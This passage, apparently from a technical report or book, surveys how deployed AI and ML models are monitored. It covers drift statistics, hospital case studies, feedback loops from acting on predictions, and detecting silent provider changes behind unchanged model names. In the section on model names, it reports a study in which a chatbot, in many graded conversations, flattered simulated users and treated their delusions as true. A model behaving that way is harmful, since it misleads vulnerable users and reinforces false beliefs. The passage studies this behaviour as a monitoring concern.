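Here $x$ and $x'$ are old records, and $y$ and $y'$ are new ones. If both sets come from the same source, old records are as similar to new ones as the records within each set are to one another, so the terms cancel. To find out how large a result chance could produce, the software repeats the calculation many times, shuffling the old and new records together each time.

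Singh also tested how well the methods detect real drift by changing the ages in his data. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected the largest change on up to 90% of drift days. Maximum mean discrepancy, with default settings, detected almost nothing. Age was one of 14 features, so the 13 unchanged ones may have diluted its effect on the similarity score. A different score might have worked better.

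### Adding up small signs

A cumulative-sum alarm can catch a small change that persists, because it adds up evidence from one case to the next. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, used this method on two commercial programs that read chest X-rays. They first estimated the normal probability, $p$, that a program would report a given finding for a patient of that age and sex. They then looked for a doubling of the odds. In the standard form of this method, the running total after each X-ray is

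$$S_t=\max\big(0,\;S_{t-1}+y_t\ln 2-\ln(1+p_t)\big)$$

where $y_t$ is 1 if the program reports the finding and 0 if it doesn't. If $p$ is 10%, each reported finding adds about 0.60 and each X-ray without one subtracts about 0.10. At the normal rate, the total tends to fall back to zero. If the odds double, it rises by about 0.03 per X-ray on average and eventually crosses the alarm limit. The researchers chose each limit by simulating 5,000 runs without drift and accepting false alarms in about 5% of them. A second total watched for the odds halving.

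Most findings stayed stable, but four set off alarms. One program began reporting a type of lung opacity more often and two findings in the aorta less often, while the other reported more masses in the middle of the chest. Neither vendor had updated its program. Luis and colleagues didn't correct for running so many charts, so some of the alarms may be due to chance. They also used old X-rays, and they had monitoring results from only one of the two sites because the other site's data passed its 30-day storage limit before they extracted it.

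This method tracks how often the program reports a finding, so an alarm could reflect a change in the patients rather than in the program's accuracy. A team can run the same calculation on errors once it knows the outcomes.

### Measuring accuracy directly or estimating it

The most direct monitor compares a model's predictions with what happened and raises an alarm if the error rate climbs. This works with many kinds of model but depends on having correct answers, so *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes the method as better suited to scheduled audits than to real-time monitoring.

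When a team has no correct answers to check a model's output against, it can estimate accuracy from the model's confidence. If answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, and the same holds at other levels, the average confidence equals the expected accuracy. A change in the world can break that relationship, so that the model gives wrong answers with high confidence.

Another way to monitor a model in use is to train several models and track how often they disagree. If they agreed on the old cases but disagree on new ones, their training probably doesn't determine how to handle the new cases. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proposes a monitor of this kind, designed not to raise an alarm when a change in the inputs doesn't reduce accuracy. A May 2026 policy brief from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, describes a group of models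 that checks the results of brain-bleed detection software and warns doctors when confidence in a result is low.

None of these estimates can detect every failure. Suppose the shop shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14 but nobody updates the assistant. Customers send the same requests, and the assistant gives the same answers with the same confidence. Several copies of the assistant would also agree on the same wrong answers.

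*What Changed?* (2026) expresses the distinction as a sum. Let $X$ be the input, $Y$ the correct answer, and $Z$ a label that marks each case as old or recent. Then

$$I(Z;X,Y)=I(Z;X)+I(Z;Y\mid X)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term on the right is the change in the inputs. The second is the change in which answer is correct for a given input, and the refund example changes only that term. On two standard sets of test data, an input monitor missed every change of the second kind. Knowing the errors doesn't guarantee a good alarm, however. One error-based detector, at its default settings, raised an alarm in 80% of runs with no change at all.

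### The cost of watching everything

Suppose the shop checks 40 measures every day, and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm. If the measures are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is

$$1-0.99^{40}\approx 33\%$$

That is about ten days a month with a false alarm. People soon start to ignore such a system or switch it off.

The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable daily false-alarm rate equally among the measures. To keep the overall rate at 5%, each of the 40 measures is limited to 0.125%. This stricter limit also misses more real changes. If a change moves one measure by three times its usual random variation, the original limit detects it on about 66% of days and the stricter one on about 41%.

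Singh reports that the correction greatly reduced false alarms, but his detailed results are identical with and without it, so they don't support that conclusion. The arithmetic is reliable if the measures are independent and their false-alarm rates are accurate. When measures tend to rise and fall together, the correction is stricter than necessary.

A team could also send immediate alerts only for the few measures with a clear link to harm and put the rest in a weekly report.

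### What monitoring has caught in hospitals

Some of the most useful monitors in medicine are simple. At the Mayo Clinic, Cook and colleagues count how many times each of 17 radiology programs runs each week. Two of the counts fell to zero. In one case, someone had changed the description attached to a type of MRI scan, so the system no longer sent those scans to the program. In the other, a change to the computer systems had stopped images from reaching the program. Before the clinic expanded its monitoring in 2024, it often learned about missing results from radiologists.

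Another fault took much longer to explain. A program that outlines arteries in the head and neck failed increasingly often during 2024. When it failed, specialists had to draw the outlines themselves, which raised the median time from 19 minutes to 44. They reported the failures, but each case looked different. The annual review compared the failures as a group and traced them to large images and thin slices, which were common on a new type of scanner. The team stopped sending such images to the program and began developing a new model. Counting runs and failures can detect when a program produces nothing, but the clinic still depends on people reviewing the output to find plausible but wrong results.

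Linking predictions to later outcomes can reveal those errors. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of a system that records each use of an AI model along with its inputs, version and, where possible, the outcome. In an intensive care unit in Bern, the records showed that a warning model's risk scores fell as a patient's latest laboratory results got older, even for patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. Staff couldn't easily notice when an alarm failed to sound. In another pilot, the records showed that predictions of whether patients would attend appointments got worse during severe weather.

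Studies that replay hospital records can compare monitors more closely, though they can't show how staff would respond. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, used 239,235 chest X-rays from before and after the arrival of COVID-19. A monitor that combined the images with the model's outputs detected the first wave after a delay. The model's average AUC across 14 conditions hardly changed.

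The monitor's sensitivity depended heavily on the amount of data. When the researchers artificially raised the share of male patients, the monitor detected a 40% increase with 4,000 images but never raised an alarm with 500. A small clinic could need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, used records from seven Toronto hospitals to simulate monitoring a model that predicts death within two weeks. Their monitor compared the model's outputs over time, without using data on which patients died. It detected changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests. Those changes lowered the model's AUC by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. The monitor did not detect a shift when two hospitals upgraded a different blood test.

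The shift caused by COVID-19 was harder to detect in this study. Comparing the whole pandemic period with earlier years showed no shift, but a monitor that checked 14 days of data at a time detected one in April 2020. A team may need both long and short windows, because a long window can average out a brief change and a short one contains less data.

Many hospitals do much less than this. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) reports that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA include a plan for monitoring after release. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a 2024 sample of US hospitals in which 58.1% monitored AI after introducing it, mostly without continuous drift detection. The Royal College of Radiologists, in *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of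 AI medical imaging devices* (2026), tells UK departments to name a person responsible for monitoring and to be especially vigilant after a change to the model, the software or the scanners.

### Whether to watch inputs or outcomes

The main argument against input monitors is that unusual inputs aren't necessarily difficult ones. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) gives an example from radio engineering in which an input monitor raised alarms in 43% of time windows under one set of harmless conditions, but in only 13% under another set that severely reduced accuracy. The table gives results for all the conditions.

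| What the monitor watched | Alarms when accuracy had fallen | Alarms when it had not |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 38% | 31% |
| The model's activations | 58% | 34% |
| The model's error, estimated with held-back data | 82% | 9% |

The input monitor barely distinguished harmful changes from harmless ones. The exact rates may not apply to medicine or language models, and many systems have no comparable way to estimate their error. *DriftGuard* (2026) similarly notes that, in software that moderates online comments, a small rise in abuse aimed at one group could matter a great deal while barely changing the overall mix of comments.

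Kore and colleagues reply that outcomes often arrive too late or cost too much to collect. In the historical part of the breast-screening study, Kelly and colleagues followed women for 39 months to find cancers that the original screening had missed. A hospital can't wait that long to learn that a new scanner is causing errors in its software. Outcomes can also mislead when people act on the predictions, for example if a warning leads to treatment that prevents the predicted death.

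Kore and colleagues consider the alarm at the start of COVID-19 useful even though the measured AUC was stable, because a model with no category for a new disease might label patients who have it as healthy. They suggest using input alarms to decide when to check accuracy properly. This is a good use for them, but a team that checks accuracy only after an input alarm would never discover the shop's outdated refund answers.

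A small random audit can fill that gap. Suppose the shop's staff read 100 conversations a week, and the assistant normally gets 4% of them wrong. If they investigate whenever they find eight or more mistakes, they will have a false alarm about one week in 20. If the error rate doubles, they have about a 55% chance of noticing in any one week and about 91% within three. They would need a larger or more targeted sample to catch rare harms.

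Someone also has to act on the alarm. Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*, describe how Stanford Health Care monitors whether its AI systems are running properly, how well they perform and what effect they have, and plans specific actions for when a system fails. If the shop finds eight mistakes in a week, it could have a named manager read another 200 conversations the next day and let that manager return customers to the old version without waiting for a meeting.

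## When acting on a model's output distorts the outcome data

When people act on a prediction, they can change the predicted outcome. The records then show what happened after they acted, so a team that uses those records to judge or retrain the model can draw the wrong conclusion.

Suppose a hospital's model predicts that 1,000 similar patients each have a 40% risk of deteriorating, which is correct if nobody treats them. The software alerts staff whenever the risk is above 30%. Staff treat all 1,000 patients and prevent half of the cases, so 200 deteriorate instead of 400, and the records show a rate of 20%. An ordinary drift monitor would now suggest that the model overestimates risk by a factor of two, even though the prediction was correct and the alerts worked.

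A model retrained on these records predicts a 20% risk for such patients. That is below the threshold, so the alerts stop, and 400 of the next 1,000 patients deteriorate. Retraining again would bring the alerts back, and the next retraining would stop them again. Keeping the older records of untreated patients in the training data only delays the first shutoff until treated patients outnumber untreated ones.

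*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem for any score that already guides treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) calls such a model a victim of its own success and contrasts it with a self-fulfilling prophecy. In the paper's hypothetical example of a self-fulfilling prophecy, a hospital has a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, and uses it only for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The model gives a stem-cell transplant patient with severe lung failure a 9% chance, so the patient goes without the machine and dies. After retraining on such deaths, the model puts the chance for such a patient at 0%.

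### Why accuracy is a poor guide to harm

A harmful model can look accurate after release. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical clinic that used to give radiotherapy to everyone with a certain end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, the clinic starts using a model that predicts survival from tumour growth, and treats only patients with slow-growing tumours, who are likely to live longest. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The patients who lose the treatment die sooner, as the model predicted, which widens the gap between the two groups and keeps the model's AUC high or even raises it.

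They also proved that if a model's predicted risks match the outcomes both before and after release, using it has made no useful difference. Either nobody's treatment changed, or it changed only for patients whom the treatment doesn't affect. The hospital model's predictions don't match the outcomes after release because its alerts prevent harm.

These proofs cover a simple setting, with one yes-or-no fact about each patient and an earlier policy of treating everyone or no one. A falling AUC can still mean that a model has broken, so the hospital needs to track how many patients deteriorate as well as how accurate the predictions are. A before-and-after comparison can mislead if other care changed at the same time. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that the FDA's principles for change control plans seem to focus mostly on predictive performance.

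### Evidence from hospital data

Most of the evidence on the size of the effect comes from simulations. In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated a self-fulfilling prophecy using 31,269 intensive-care records from Boston, in which about 10% of patients died. They assumed that doctors would give only palliative care to any patient the model predicted would die. Whenever the model wrongly predicted a death, the simulation changed the recorded outcome to death before retraining the model.

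One model at first wrongly flagged 20% of survivors. That share kept rising over 50 updates, but the AUC stayed flat because the model still ranked patients in roughly the right order. In another test, a model trained on data up to 1997 and never updated beat one that researchers updated every year with the altered outcomes. When the outcomes were not altered, the updated model was much better.

The researchers describe this as a worst case because the patient died every time the doctors believed a false alarm. The damage grew more slowly when the simulated doctors followed only some of the predictions. The best repair they tried was to discard every new record in which the model had predicted death, although this also discarded its correct predictions of death. Never updating a model isn't a safe general policy either. In a follow-up, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning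 Models* (2022), the same team says updates are essential when conditions change but warns that they can amplify a model's errors.

In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, Vaid and colleagues (2023) used 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston to simulate staff intervening in response to predictions. They set each model to flag 90% of patients who had the outcome it predicted, then measured specificity, the share of other patients it left unflagged.

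| Simulated change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Retraining a death-prediction model once after use | Specificity fell by 9% to 39% |
| Building a death-prediction model after staff had begun using a kidney-injury model | Specificity fell by 8% to 15% |
| Using both models at once | Each lowered the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

The researchers varied how often staff followed the models and how well the treatments worked. Real hospitals usually don't know either figure in advance. The kidney-injury result poses the biggest problem for a team that keeps careful change records, because its own model and data pipeline can stay the same while a different model changes the outcomes. The records should therefore also list other models that affect the same patients.

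Field evidence is thinner. In Bern, Noori and colleagues found a link between a warning model's alarms and later laboratory orders, whose results feed back into the model, but the patient's deterioration could have caused both the alarm and the order. In Scotland, family doctors could see version 3 of a score for the risk of emergency hospital admission while researchers were developing version 4. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* acknowledges that doctors might have acted on the old score, which would have complicated the update. Neither case shows how large the distortion was.

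### Outcomes that nobody sees

A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Suppose its model estimates a 30% risk of default for applicants from a certain town when the true risk is 5%, and the lender refuses anyone above 20%. Nobody from the town gets a loan, so the lender gets no repayment data that could reveal the error. If the model had instead rated risky applicants as safe, defaults would soon have exposed the mistake. Retraining therefore tends to correct underestimates of risk, but not overestimates that lead the lender to refuse loans.

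*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses a similar problem in software that decides where to send police. In its model, an officer visits one of two areas each day, and the chance of visiting each area is proportional to the number of crimes recorded there. Any crime the officer finds is added to that area's count. If a visit finds crime 10% of the time in area A and 11% of the time in area B, B should get about 52% of the visits to match the crime rates. The paper proves that the officer will instead end up going almost exclusively to B.

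This happens because B gains records both from having slightly more crime and from having more visits. A simplified version shows how quickly the gap can grow. If patrols start out equal and each month's patrols follow only the previous month's records, the ratio of patrols in B to patrols in A after $k$ months is

$$\left(\frac{0.11}{0.10}\right)^k = 1.1^k$$

After 30 months, B gets about 95% of patrols. In the original model, even two areas with identical crime rates can end up with very different shares of the patrols. If each starts with one recorded crime, every final split is equally likely.

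The researchers then used data on two areas of Oakland, California. Based on estimated drug use, the area with more of it should have received 56.7% of the police. When the model learned only from crimes that officers found, it assigned all the police to that area. Adding crimes reported by residents reduced the error but did not remove it. The researchers also ran PredPol, a commercial policing program, through 300 simulated years. Its allocations varied widely between runs and did not settle at the right share.

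The past incident counts were real, but the patrols and the crimes they found were simulated, so the results aren't evidence that the loop occurred in Oakland. The simulations also assumed that officers find crime, and residents report it, at rates that match the true crime rate. Actual reporting varies by area and type of crime.

Their fix is to ignore more of the records from heavily patrolled areas. If an area gets 90% of the visits, the program ignores 90% of the crimes that officers find there. With this change, both the simple model and PredPol settled around the right share. The fix can't help the lender with the town it never lends to, because there are no records to adjust.

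### When retraining stops changing the model

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Sometimes the influence is intended. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes US school districts that predict which students may not graduate in order to help them.

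Let $\theta$ be a model's weights and $D(\theta)$ the distribution of cases and outcomes that results from using that model. A model $\theta_s$ is stable if

$$\theta_s = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta_s)}\big[\ell(Z;\theta)\big]$$

When $\theta_s$ is in use, no other model fits the resulting data better than $\theta_s$ does, so retraining on that data gives the same model back.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining reaches a stable model if the loss function is suitably well behaved and a small change in the model changes the data only slightly. The hospital's alert threshold breaks the second condition, because a prediction just above 30% leads to a 20% rate of deterioration and one just below leads to 40%. No prediction matches the rate it leads to, so retraining keeps switching the alerts on and off.

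Even a stable model can be bad for patients. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment. If a score of 30% leads to a milder treatment that leaves the risk at exactly 30%, the score is perfectly calibrated and retraining won't change it. But the patient's risk is three times what it would have been with full treatment.

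A stable model's error can be far above the lowest possible, as Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) note in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, although Perdomo and colleagues proved that the two are close under certain conditions. Aiming for the lowest error is also risky, because a model can become more accurate by making outcomes easier to predict. In simulations for *Actions Have Consequences* (2026), models that accounted for their own predictions were sometimes much more accurate, but using them to maximise accuracy could lead to too much or too little care.

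### Estimating the untreated risk

The hospital needs to record each alert and what staff did about it to interpret its outcomes. Vaid and colleagues concluded that hospitals may have to record model use for predictive models to remain viable. Balcarcel and colleagues add that an apparent loss of accuracy could be a sign of success if staff usually follow the alerts.

The team can't simply retrain on the patients whom staff chose not to treat, because those patients tend to be healthier than the ones who were treated. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 patients look ill and 200 look well. Without treatment, 47.5% of those who look ill and 10% of those who look well would deteriorate, which gives the same 40% overall. Staff treat 90% of the patients who look ill and 20% of those who look well.

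| Patients | Total | Left untreated | Deteriorated without treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look ill | 800 | 80 | 38 |
| Look well | 200 | 160 | 16 |

Of the 240 untreated patients, 54 deteriorate, or 22.5%. A model trained on them alone would still fall below the alert threshold.

A causal estimate can correct this by dividing each count by the chance that such a patient went untreated:

$$\frac{1}{1000}\left(\frac{38}{0.1}+\frac{16}{0.8}\right)=40\%$$

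Each untreated patient who looks ill now counts as ten patients, to represent the nine whom staff treated as well. The same adjustment matters for monitoring. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) warns that the measured accuracy of a model that predicts hospital readmissions will be biased unless the calculation accounts for each patient's chance of treatment.

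The correction works only if the records include whatever made staff think a patient looked ill. It also needs some untreated patients of every kind, so it would fail if staff treated everyone who looked ill. Greater trust in a model therefore leaves less evidence for checking it. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) uses simulations to examine how excessive trust may delay the discovery that a model has got worse. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) describes a general trade-off between changing the world with predictions and learning from it.

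With a randomly chosen held-out group, the hospital can estimate the untreated risk without modeling the staff's decisions. Suppose it gives no alerts for 100 of the 1,000 patients and, as before, nobody is treated without an alert. About 40 of the 100 deteriorate, so the untreated risk is still about 40%, give or take ten points. Another 180 deteriorate among the 900 with alerts, for a total of 220. The total would have been 200 if everyone had alerts and 400 if retraining had switched them off.

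Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues calculated how large such a group should be. If $N$ is the total number of people and $n$ the number held out, the total cost is

$$\ell(n)=k_1 n+k_2(n)(N-n)$$

where $k_1$ is the average cost for a person without a score and $k_2(n)$ is the average cost for a person with a score trained on $n$ held-out people. A larger group gives a better score but leaves more people without one.

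Their example was a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication that aspirin can help prevent. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, they estimated that the best size was 10,271, or about 2.6%. A second method gave 13,313 with almost the same expected number of cases, so the exact size matters little. They didn't have the original patient data and used synthetic data designed to resemble it.

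Similarly, a lender could approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse, and a police force could send some patrols to randomly chosen areas. The lender would have to accept some bad loans to learn which of these applicants repay.

Hospitals can also randomise whole wards, so that doctors are less likely to use what they learn from the alerts when treating held-out patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider such a trial the best way to find out whether using a model helps patients. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

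### Whether it is right to withhold alerts

One objection is that the hospital would be denying some patients an alert that it believes halves their risk. In the example, 20 more people deteriorate as a result.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that refusing to hold anyone out can be worse, because everyone then depends on an increasingly inaccurate score. Held-out patients also receive standard care, so in the pre-eclampsia example doctors would keep prescribing aspirin under existing guidelines. The paper's figures imply roughly 15 to 35 extra cases among the 10,271 held-out women. The researchers accept that if it is unacceptable for even one patient to go without a score, the hospital must use a less accurate one. They find holding patients out easier to defend for less serious conditions, such as tooth decay.

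These replies make a good case for the population as a whole but a weaker one for the person held out, because the benefit goes mainly to later patients, who get the updated score. The case is also weaker where detailed treatment records would support a reliable causal estimate. It is strongest when doctors don't know whether the alerts still help, the same uncertainty that justifies many clinical trials. Doctors would also need to agree, and Adam and colleagues doubt that they would accept a system that randomly treats similar patients differently.

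One compromise is to withhold alerts only for patients whose predicted risk is just above the threshold. If the hospital chose the threshold well, the benefits of treatment should only slightly outweigh its burdens for these patients, so they would lose little without an alert. The hospital could use their outcomes to check whether the threshold is still right, but it would learn nothing about the patients at highest risk.

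## Detecting changes behind an unchanged model name

Even careful outcome records can mislead a team that uses a provider's model, because the provider can change the system without changing the model's name. Suppose the shop had built its assistant on such a model instead of a downloaded one. Its software would send each customer's message, with the model's name, to the provider's API, the connection that lets one company's programs use another's. If refund mistakes doubled one week, the shop's change records would show the same prompt and data as before, and staff might conclude that customers were asking harder questions even if the provider had changed the system.

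### What a model name fixes

An alias is a model name that can point to different versions over time. OpenAI's documentation states that the name gpt-5-chat-latest "points to the GPT-5 snapshot currently used in ChatGPT", according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026). A customer who uses that name gets a new version whenever ChatGPT does.

A snapshot gives a stronger guarantee, but mainly about the weights. Willison recalls in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that Anthropic has said it doesn't change a released model's weights without changing the version number. The same post reports that an upgrade to Anthropic's serving software made some of Opus 4.1's answers worse for 56.5 hours in August 2025.

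The provider can still change the standing instructions, safety filters, numerical precision or hardware. Even the number of other customers can matter, because servers process requests in batches and the size of the batch can slightly alter the calculation. The same request can therefore get different answers even with the randomness turned off (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026, *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*).

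A provider can also send a request to a different model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says automated monitors look for suspicious activity in requests to GPT-5.3-Codex and route high-risk requests to the less capable GPT-5.2. In January 2026, Together AI, which hosts other developers' models, redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a model from a different series with twice as many weights. The old name included a version number, so a customer could easily have taken it for a fixed snapshot.

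### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes in unusual detail how a model can get worse under the same name. Users began complaining about Claude in early August. Anthropic opened an investigation late that month and found three separate faults in its serving systems.

The earliest was a routing error. On 5 August, about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers that Anthropic had set up for a forthcoming feature, which would let the model read a million word fragments at once. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work among its servers made the error much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests.

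About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some were affected much more than others because the system tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server. Customers who reached Claude through other companies were less affected: misrouting peaked at 0.18% of requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

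On 25 August, Anthropic also misconfigured its servers that use Google's chips. These servers occasionally gave a high probability to word fragments that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain Thai or Chinese characters. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 had this problem until 28 August, and Sonnet 4 had it until 2 September.

A repair caused the remaining fault. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that Claude's calculations on Google's chips sometimes dropped the most likely next word fragment when randomness was turned off. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so they could rank different fragments as most likely. Engineers added a workaround.

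In late August 2025, Anthropic fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely fragments. Without the workaround, the shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the outcome. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. It did not report what share of requests were affected by this bug or by the misconfigured servers.

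Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety tests, and it normally tries changes on a small group of users first. It gave several reasons for missing the faults. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and the tests were too noisy to reveal the decline. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The symptoms also differed between platforms, so the complaints seemed random. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's routine change.

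An average score can easily hide a fault like the routing error. If 0.8% of 1,000 test questions went to the wrong servers and the model got all of them wrong, its score would fall by at most 0.8 points. That is less than the standard error of the score, which is about 1.3 points for a model that gets 80% of questions right. A test that ran only on correctly configured servers would show no fall. Anthropic said it would start running quality tests continuously on its live systems.

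### Later accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic

In October 2025, OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its programming tool, Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found no single large fault. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so the team removed it. A bug in how the system chose word fragments made some answers switch language mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

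Part of the decline came from how people used the tool. When a conversation outgrows the space available, Codex replaces it with a summary. More sessions were becoming long enough for this to happen, and performance fell with each summary. The team also found that the software had begun adding two extra line breaks to each request, but concluded that they made no difference.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes three more changes that users noticed before the company's tests did:

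- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code to make it faster. It told users about the change, and reversed it on 7 April after they complained.
- On 26 March, it released an update meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned after an hour away. Because of a bug, the software kept clearing it for the rest of the session, so Claude forgot why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
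- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem, but a broader set of tests later included one in which scores fell by 3%. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

The bug in the reasoning history got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to the display suppressed it in most of the sessions where staff might have seen it. Anthropic now plans to have more employees use exactly the same version as the public.

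None of these three changes affected the API, so a researcher who tested the models through it would have found nothing wrong while people using Claude Code were getting worse answers.

### Lost ability or changed habits

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, is the best-known early study of such changes. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

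The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that these results showed a change in behaviour rather than a loss of ability. Every number in the first test was prime, so a model that had switched from guessing "prime" to guessing "not prime" would show the same collapse. Chen and colleagues later added numbers that weren't prime and found that accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%. In the programming test, the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running directly even if it was correct.

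The objection is right about ability, but when a customer's software passes each answer straight to another program, three unexpected formatting marks can do as much damage as a wrong answer. A formatting change is often easier to fix, though, because the customer can strip out the marks or ask for a different format.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that the study also compared versions that OpenAI had explicitly labelled as different. The study therefore shows what could happen to a customer using an alias, but it isn't evidence that a snapshot changed. Some disagreement would also have occurred without an update. Kaplan reports that when the researchers asked the same version again, its answers differed 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another.

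In a more recent example with a single API name, Kirgis and colleagues used tests in which one language model plays a person drifting into delusion or conspiracy theories and talks to a chatbot for 20 turns. Graders count harmful behaviour, such as flattery and treating a delusion as true, and helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help.

The behaviour of the model served as gpt-5-chat-latest reversed between two runs of the same 14 conversation openings, in August and October 2025. Harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour by roughly ten to one in August, and helpful behaviour led by a similar factor in October. A language model produced these scores. Human graders, who scored only the October conversations, also found more helpful than harmful behaviour, but by a smaller ratio of about 2.6 to one.

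Fourteen conversations is a small sample, but the swing was very large. Scores for ChatGPT-4o's API stayed about the same between the two dates, so the grading and the simulated user probably did not cause the reversal. The name was an alias, so OpenAI had not promised that the model would stay the same. The change was an improvement, but it would have left a safety audit from August badly out of date by October, and an equally large change for the worse could have reached customers in the same way.

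ChatGPT-4o suggested outside help about 40 times as often on the website as it did through the API name that was supposed to represent it, so an audit of one can't replace an audit of the other.

### Testing a model from outside

A customer can't inspect the provider's servers, but can send the same requests regularly and check whether the pattern of answers has changed. Language models answer with some randomness, so the customer has to compare samples of answers rather than single answers.

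*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats detecting such changes as a two-sample test. The tester sends a fixed set of prompts to two services, or to one service at two times, and collects several answers to each prompt. The tester then compares the samples using maximum mean discrepancy, which some drift monitors also use, and counts two answers as similar if they have the same text in the same positions.

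This test needs only the text of the answers, so it works on almost any service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used it on unofficial services that claim to resell well-known models. One reseller's GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini both differed from the official versions on mathematics and science questions. The paper warns that passing the test doesn't prove a reseller supplies the real model, because the test covers only the answers collected.

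Small changes to a model are hard to detect from the text it produces. Suppose an update lowers the probability that an answer begins with "Yes" from 30% to 28%. A tester who saw only the answers would need about 8,000 from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Some APIs reveal the probabilities themselves, and Chauvin and colleagues used these in their 2025 study. They sent the single letter "x", asked for one word fragment in reply, and recorded the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest fragments. These numbers fluctuate slightly even when nobody has changed the model, so the researchers averaged them over many requests. If $\bar a_i$ is the average for fragment $i$ in the earlier sample, $\bar b_i$ is the average in the later one, and there are $n$ fragments, the difference is

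$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i-\bar b_i\right|$$

Shuffling the two samples together shows how large $S$ could be by chance. In tests on open models, this method detected a single step of fine-tuning on one example. Changes made with LoRA, which trains a small add-on, were much harder to detect because one LoRA step moved the weights of a small Qwen model about 3,000 times less than a step of full fine-tuning.

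They then checked 189 endpoints (each a model served by one provider) from ten providers every hour for over four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, so the hosted version of a model can apparently change even when anyone can download its weights. Open-weight models had more suspected changes partly because they made up most of the endpoints, but their rate was also higher. The endpoints run by OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure had three suspected changes in 11.3 endpoint-years of observation, compared with 34 in 31.5 endpoint-years for the other providers.

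### Questions with two nearly tied answers

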